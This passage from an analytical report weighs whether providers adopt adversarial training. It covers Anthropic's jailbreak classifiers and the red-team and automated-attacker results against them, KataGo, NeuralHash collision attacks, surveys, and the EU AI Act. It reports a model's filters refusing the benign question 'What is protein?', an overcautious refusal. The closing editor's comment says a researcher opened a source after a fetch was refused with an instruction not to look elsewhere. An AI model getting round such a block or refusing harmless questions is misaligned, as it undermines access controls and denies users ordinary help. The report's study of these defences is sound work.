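The compute saving is large and well supported. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to compute, which fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

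The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break and each query were an independent attempt, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in the last system about 15% of the time. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in the three newer systems combined, over 993,000 queries. A result that good would happen by chance about 5% of the time if those systems were no more robust than the first. The newer designs are probably more robust, but the table is not enough to rank them reliably.

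The absence of a universal jailbreak against the final system is weaker evidence. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the original pair of classifiers. At that rate, testers would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time. But the later testers had practice questions, grading guides and rewards of up to $35,000, which should have made them more effective.

### New data and new design

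Most of the successor's gains came from its design. The exchange classifier was the existing input classifier applied to the whole conversation without special training, so new data cannot explain its better result. The two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but an updated larger classifier accounts for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of 1.8 for the other changes. The probe cut compute by another factor of 8. It needed only about a quarter of the training data, and more data did not improve it.

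Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The rate had already fallen to 0.073% with separate input and output classifiers, so about nine-tenths of the drop came before the new design. Retraining may explain some of the drop, but thresholds also changed and the two systems covered different fields. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

The best evidence that new data helps comes from the 2025 experiments, in which training on examples from the list of permitted topics improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms. Larger datasets and more kinds of rewording also helped. The prototype's successor had all these changes as well as new thresholds and a smaller base model, so the drop in refusals from 44% to 1.74% was only partly due to data.

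Cunningham and colleagues presented the final system at a 2026 conference, and it appears to be the newest version with a published design. Its 0.05% refusal rate was measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may not apply to later models. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters on Claude Fable 5 and moved the user to a less capable model. Anthropic had set stricter filters because Fable 5 was much better at hacking. The question soon got a normal answer. One example cannot establish the overall rate, but it shows that a provider can lose an earlier improvement by choosing a more cautious setting.

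### Stronger attackers

The main objection to these results is that resisting one group of testers does not predict resistance to a later group that studies the defence and has better tools. Anthropic's own tests support this objection. No tester in the bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

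In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that the company may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than bounties can simulate, including state-sponsored teams.

Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had met the goal. It tested its automated attacker on eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of deployed classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. The attacks took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

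This is the strongest evidence for the objection, because the same classifiers did worse against a new attacker than against the people paid to break them. It does not show how easily the classifiers fail in absolute terms, since an attack can beat the best human submission without getting a complete answer. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which should clarify whether the automated attacker had access that an outsider would lack. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that Anthropic presented no independent validation.

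### Layers and retraining

Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to expose new weaknesses in the classifiers and recommended using other defences alongside them, including monitoring for new jailbreaks and making quick repairs. Anthropic later described these layers in a report on its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models. They include classifiers that act during a conversation, monitoring afterwards, access limits, bug bounties, threat intelligence and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. When Anthropic activated the standard with Claude Opus 4, it said it expected to keep refining the protections.

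Monitoring accounts is a good defence against ordinary attackers. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own servers, whereas NeuralHash runs on users' devices, so Anthropic can see failed attempts and restrict an account before its owner succeeds. Finding the one vulnerability in the final system took 198,000 queries across all testers, and that much suspicious activity would be hard to hide. But someone who bought or borrowed a working jailbreak would leave far fewer traces.

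Layers of defence also work only when they are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), that the biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Better training would not have helped. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that software errors can defeat even a perfect classifier.

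The case for fast retraining is less complete, because neither paper on the classifiers tests repeated retraining with a fresh attacker after each round. A constitution makes it easy to generate new training examples, and Sharma and colleagues say they used this to fix weaknesses during development. But a provider can retrain only on attacks it knows about, and KataGo's repeated rounds of adversarial training showed that resistance to known attacks may not extend to the next variant.

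Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated attacks to improve future training data. Anthropic's new attacker could provide examples that defeat the current classifier, whereas the 2025 text generator did not specifically search for such examples. Anthropic would also need reliably labelled harmless examples similar to those attacks, or it could repeat the problem that led Sharma and colleagues to leave automated attacks out of their chemical-weapons system.

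## Whether a provider adopts adversarial training in a later version

Whether a provider will use adversarial training in its next version is a separate question from how well the method works, and the answer depends on what counts as using it. Three predictions are worth keeping apart:

- **Some training on attacks.** The developer adds inputs that fooled an earlier version, or imitations of them, to the training data with correct labels.
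- **The full loop.** The developer attacks the current model, trains on the results, attacks the updated model, and continues for several rounds.
- **White-box resistance.** Someone who has the new weights and designs an attack for them succeeds less than 10% of the time within a stated small budget. A perceptual hash has to pass this test for both evasion and collisions.

Each is less likely than the one before. Adding attack examples requires little more than a file of them, while the loop needs an automatic attack and the compute to run it repeatedly. Even a developer who runs the loop well will usually miss the 10% mark, which is arbitrary but not extreme. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network at the top of RobustBench in April 2026 still misclassifies about 21% of the images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

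### Apple, KataGo and Anthropic compared

| | Apple (NeuralHash) | KataGo | Anthropic (classifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the attack public? | Yes, with working code | Yes, with game records | Partly; Anthropic paid most of the attackers and published summaries |
| Did the product stay in use? | Apple cancelled the scanning plan; the hash stayed on devices | Yes | Yes |
| Who held the weights? | Every user's device | Anyone who downloaded them | Anthropic only |
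| What did retraining cost? | Not disclosed | Well under 1% of training games | Not disclosed |
| What changed next? | Lower-precision weights, without explanation | Attack positions in the training data | New training data and a new design |

KataGo's developer and Anthropic both trained on attacks, and both had a product in use that people kept attacking. Neither clearly ran the full loop of attacking and retraining. For KataGo, outside researchers did most of the attacking and the developer did the retraining. Apple's model was the most exposed of the three, but Apple had the least reason to repair it because it had given up the use that made attacks matter.

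These three cases cannot establish how often providers adopt adversarial training. Two adoptions in a random sample of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and this sample is not random. All three cases drew attention because someone published an attack, and a published attack gives the provider a reason to retrain. Far more models have never been publicly attacked, and their developers probably adopt adversarial training less often.

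### Surveys of industry practice

Surveys cover more organisations but ask broader questions. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. They warn that their sample may not represent industry as a whole. Ten organisations relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two built their systems without existing toolkits or platforms. An organisation that uses a supplier's model usually cannot retrain it against attacks, so a few large suppliers decide for many users whether to adopt adversarial training.

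The largest of these surveys, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), covered 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had experienced threats or expected to become a target. This fits the three cases, although the direction of causation is uncertain, since an organisation with more defences may notice more attacks. Practitioners who dismissed an attack often did so because they thought their application or deployment made it infeasible.

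Only 28.7% of the practitioners said they knew about adversarial machine learning, compared with 82% for machine learning in general. The first figure is probably lower across industry. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests robustness, and some people they contacted declined because they felt they knew too little.

More recent evidence is thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, but a machine learning background had no clear link with concern. With 12 respondents and six comparisons, this is at most a hint that the people who train models are not the ones most concerned about attacks.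 Kakkad and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which practitioners prioritised functionality over security.

These results seem to conflict with NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, which describes adversarial training as "widely used in single modality applications", meaning models that handle only one kind of input, such as images. NIST gives no figure. Its description may be true of research, or of a few firms with security teams, but not of most deployed models. A count of an organisation's defences cannot settle this, because it does not show which defences the organisation chose.

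### Public attacks, continued use and available recipes

A public attack gives the developer both a reason to act and training data. KataGo's developer could take losing positions from published games. Attack code can also supply training data for a perceptual hash, because the developer can run it on any collection of images and label the results automatically.

Whether the product is still in use matters at least as much. Each failure of a live product means a lost game, a harmful answer or a wrong match, while failures of a withdrawn product mainly harm the provider's reputation. Apple's response to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel shows that the company still does some work on NeuralHash, but that work concerned natural collisions, not attacks.

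Finding a training method is no longer a serious obstacle for small models. A company the size of Apple could try the DINOHash or CertPHash method with an afternoon of compute, although producing a hash that also distinguishes between different images would take much longer.

### Rules and standards

The EU's AI Act could add legal pressure. Its Article 15 deals with robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the provisions as requiring systems to withstand disruptions to their performance. They also find shortcomings in the wording and relate the provisions to the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 calls for. The choice of benchmark will matter a great deal, because one that used only old attacks would reward limited training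 on attacks, while one that required a new adaptive attack would push providers towards the full loop.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. Amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set the following dates:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
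| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Apart from those for public authorities, high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers therefore have to consider robustness when they significantly redesign a system, but the rule also gives them a reason to leave old designs alone. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on attacks would count as a significant change.

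The Act's rules for high-risk systems would also not cover some of the systems discussed here. A Go program is not a high-risk system, and a scanner for known images is not clearly one. Anthropic's models fit better under the separate rules for general-purpose models.

NIST's report is technically authoritative but imposes no duty. It lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient against evasion, together with randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. It also warns that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires more computation. It deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide what to do about these trade-offs.

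In fields such as avionics and cryptography, formal verification offers strong assurances but is very expensive, and NIST finds that developers use it mainly where regulations require it. This suggests that a firm rule could matter a lot for adversarial training too. Adversarial training is much less expensive, but it has the same commercial weakness, because customers see the lost accuracy every day and see the benefit only when someone attacks.

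Standards for perceptual hashes have so far emphasised speed, accuracy and privacy. In 2008, Microsoft, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the researcher Hany Farid set four requirements for scanning technology (reproduced by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel). The technology had to process an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag at most one image in 50 billion, correctly classify at least 99% of illegal images, and avoid extracting or sharing identifiable content. None of the four covers deliberate attacks, so a developer who gave up some accuracy for robustness to them would do worse on the requirements.

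### Accuracy, compute and simpler defences

The strongest general reason against adopting adversarial training is the loss of accuracy, which affects every user, including the great majority who never attack the system. NIST notes that optimising for robustness can also make a system less fair, so a provider has to check the error rate for each group as well as the overall rate. If a hash already confuses some faces with each other, an increase in false matches could do more harm than the evasion that the training prevents.

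Adversarial training adds little computation for a network as small as NeuralHash, so compute is a weaker reason against adopting it there than for a large model. A model that accepts text, images and sound has seven combinations of input to train against, because an attacker can alter any one of them, any two, or all three. NIST warns that the computation required may become prohibitive as the combinations increase, and that defences trained on one kind of input at a time are unlikely to withstand attacks on several kinds at once.

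Many real attackers use much simpler methods than the ones the loop prepares for. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing optimised changes. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including by people who wore masks or showed videos of someone else.

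A provider who studies logs like these will probably add cropped and blurred examples to the next training set. This is some training on attacks, and it may be the most sensible response to the provider's actual attackers. Such logs give little reason to run gradient attacks for several rounds. That argument weakens once attack tools are easy to download, because unskilled attackers can then use optimised attacks without understanding them.

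Providers can also add defences that leave the model's weights unchanged, including query limits, account monitoring, a second hash, human review and wrappers such as DualShield. Platforms already rely heavily on review. Meta reported that 0.12% of its matches in 2024 were false positives after appeals, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that this required substantial human checking and the temporary storage of wrongly flagged content. Review may be enough for a provider mainly worried about wrongful accusations, but it does not address evasion, so a provider mainly worried about missed material should not rely on it alone.

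### Hashing the list again

A provider that uses a perceptual hash compares uploads with a stored list of hashes. A new hash function can make that list useless, because the old and new codes for the same image may have nothing in common. Classifiers and game programs do not have this obstacle.

The provider often cannot update the hash list on its own. Under Apple's plan, as Struppek and colleagues describe it, child protection agencies were to supply the hashes, so Apple would not need the images. A good perceptual hash also contains too little information for anyone to reconstruct the image. Researchers have partly reconstructed images from PhotoDNA hashes, but a partial reconstruction would be an unreliable basis for a new hash, and making one of abuse material would raise legal problems. If the hashes change, someone who lawfully holds the original images therefore has to run the new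 function on them.

At the required speed of two milliseconds per image, one computer could recompute the hashes for a list of ten million images in less than six hours. Getting every contributing organisation to install the new function, check its output and distribute the result would be harder. Any entry whose original image nobody kept would drop out of the list. The provider would also need both the old and new lists during the changeover, because some devices would still run the old function. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, so replacing its function would involve many parties.

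A developer can avoid some of this by training the new model to reproduce the old codes, as the developers of DINOHash and CertPHash did. The imitation has to be very accurate if the system requires identical hashes:

| Share of bits the new model reproduces | Listed images whose 96-bit hash stays identical |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 99% | 38% |
| 95% | 0.7% |

These figures assume that errors in different bits are independent. At 99%, a system that tolerates seven differing bits would keep almost every entry, but it would lose about one bit of that tolerance on average before anyone edited or attacked the picture. At 95%, it would lose nearly five bits on average, and the provider would have to rehash the list. A provider that wants to remove the old hash's natural collisions has to change the codes in any case.

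A scanner's developer might wait longer to adopt adversarial training than KataGo's developers or Anthropic, partly because the scanner depends on a list of stored hashes that others maintain. This does not explain Apple's choices since 2022, because Apple no longer plans to compare users' photographs with the list. If NeuralHash's undisclosed current purpose involves stored hashes, the obstacle could still apply in another form.

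### Testing a new version from outside

Providers rarely publish their training methods, but an outsider who can run both versions can learn a good deal by attacking them:

1. Run the stored attack examples on the old version, to confirm that they still work.
2. Run the same examples on the new version.
3. Attack the new version from scratch, with the same source images, perturbation budget, number of steps and definition of success.
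4. Repeat step 3 with an attack adapted to the new version and with one that uses no gradients.

| Old examples on the new version | New attack on the new version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeeds | No visible gain in robustness |
| Fail | Succeeds as easily as before | The weights changed, but robustness may not have |
| Fail | Succeeds, but needs larger changes or more steps | Some gain in robustness |
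| Fail | Fails, even when adapted or without gradients | A real gain against these attacks |
| Succeed | Fails | The new attack is faulty, since the old examples prove that a successful change exists |

The second row is the easiest to misread because attack examples are fitted to particular weights, so ordinary retraining with a different random start could stop many of them from working. KataGo's May 2024 version, which was trained on attacks, resisted the previous attacker but still lost most of its games to a newly adapted one.

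For a hash, the tester has to recompute both hashes in every comparison. An old collision example pairs an altered image with a target image, and the attack still works if their new hashes match. Comparing the altered image's new hash with the target's old one would almost always make the attack appear to fail, even if the new version were just as weak.

The 2021 attack on NeuralHash is a good baseline because Struppek and colleagues recorded the number of steps it took and how much it changed the images, as well as its success rate. For each of 10,000 images, they chose the nearest target from a list of 20,580 hashes of dog photographs and allowed up to 10,000 optimisation steps. The attack took 1,190 steps on average and changed the images by an average ℓ2 norm of 20.8. A fair repeat would use the same images and the same method of choosing targets, since a randomly chosen target would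 be harder to reach and would make the new version look stronger. If the success rate stayed near 91% but the average change doubled, the new hash would be more robust, which the success rate alone would not show.

Nobody has published such a repeat for Apple's later macOS model, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could run only as a black box. Researchers with only black-box access can still try the old adversarial examples and query attacks, but if those failed, it would be weaker evidence than if a white-box attack failed.

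NIST reports that models compressed to low-precision numbers inherit the weaknesses of the originals, and that rounding errors can make them more vulnerable. Its main examples use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so the effect of Apple's 16-bit format is probably smaller. Step 4 guards against defences that work only against the standard attack. NIST cites work in which researchers broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

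Even a real gain in robustness does not prove that the provider used adversarial training, because a larger network or better data could also help. A tester with the weights can look for a more specific sign by gradually raising the perturbation budget. Adversarially trained networks can fail quickly beyond the budget they were trained on, as the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues did. A sharp drop soon after a conventional value such as 8/255 would therefore suggest adversarial training, while a smooth decline would be inconclusive.

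Outsiders can do much less with a model that stays on the provider's servers. They cannot run an old version after the provider withdraws it, and the provider may block their accounts during the attack. Regulators sometimes have better access. Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can order a provider to give access to a system and explain it, and can appoint independent experts to help. These powers cover systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, with some exceptions. Most of the information gathered would stay confidential, so the public might learn only whether the Office had found a breach.

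### Estimates

The probabilities below are the author's judgement. They apply to the first version with new weights released after someone publishes a successful attack on the current one.

| Situation | Some training on attacks | Full loop | White-box resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in use, and the provider can retrain freely | 80% | 35% | 3% |
| Scanner in use, with a list of hashes that others maintain | 45% | 15% | 2% |
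| Product withdrawn, or its purpose undisclosed | 15% | 5% | Less than 1% |

KataGo and Anthropic belong in the first row because both trained on attacks. The estimate there is only 80% because they are known cases of providers who responded, and other providers may settle for monitoring and filters. The estimate for the full loop is much lower because neither clearly ran it, despite having more expertise than most. Automated attackers like the one Anthropic announced in October 2026 should make the loop more common among large AI companies over the next few years.

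The estimate in the second row is lower mainly because of the stored list and because human review is available. NeuralHash belongs in the third row because Apple does not offer the scanning feature and so has little to gain from making it resist attacks. If Apple revived the scanning plan, the second row would apply, and the probability of some training on attacks should then be somewhat above 45% because attacks on NeuralHash are already public.

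White-box resistance is improbable in every case because a provider can't achieve it through more effort alone. The best classifiers miss the 10% mark, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that designing hashes to resist white-box attacks is a much harder open problem than designing them to resist black-box attacks. CertPHash comes closest. On small photographs, it passes the mark for evasion but not for collisions, so a scanner that ran the full loop would have a slightly better chance of becoming resistant than a classifier would, about one in eight compared with one in twelve.

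A binding requirement to pass a fresh adaptive attack could raise the full-loop estimate for products in use to perhaps 60%, because providers know how to run that loop. It would raise the estimate for white-box resistance much less until someone publishes a method that keeps the success rates of both kinds of attack below 10% on full-sized photographs without matching unrelated ones.

<!-- Editor's note: S6 (the Commission's text of Article 15) is not used. The researcher's note says an earlier fetch of the article was refused with an instruction not to look for that page elsewhere, and S6 was opened after that. The section therefore does not state what Article 15 says about adversarial examples; if S6 is cleared for use, that belongs under "Rules and standards". -->
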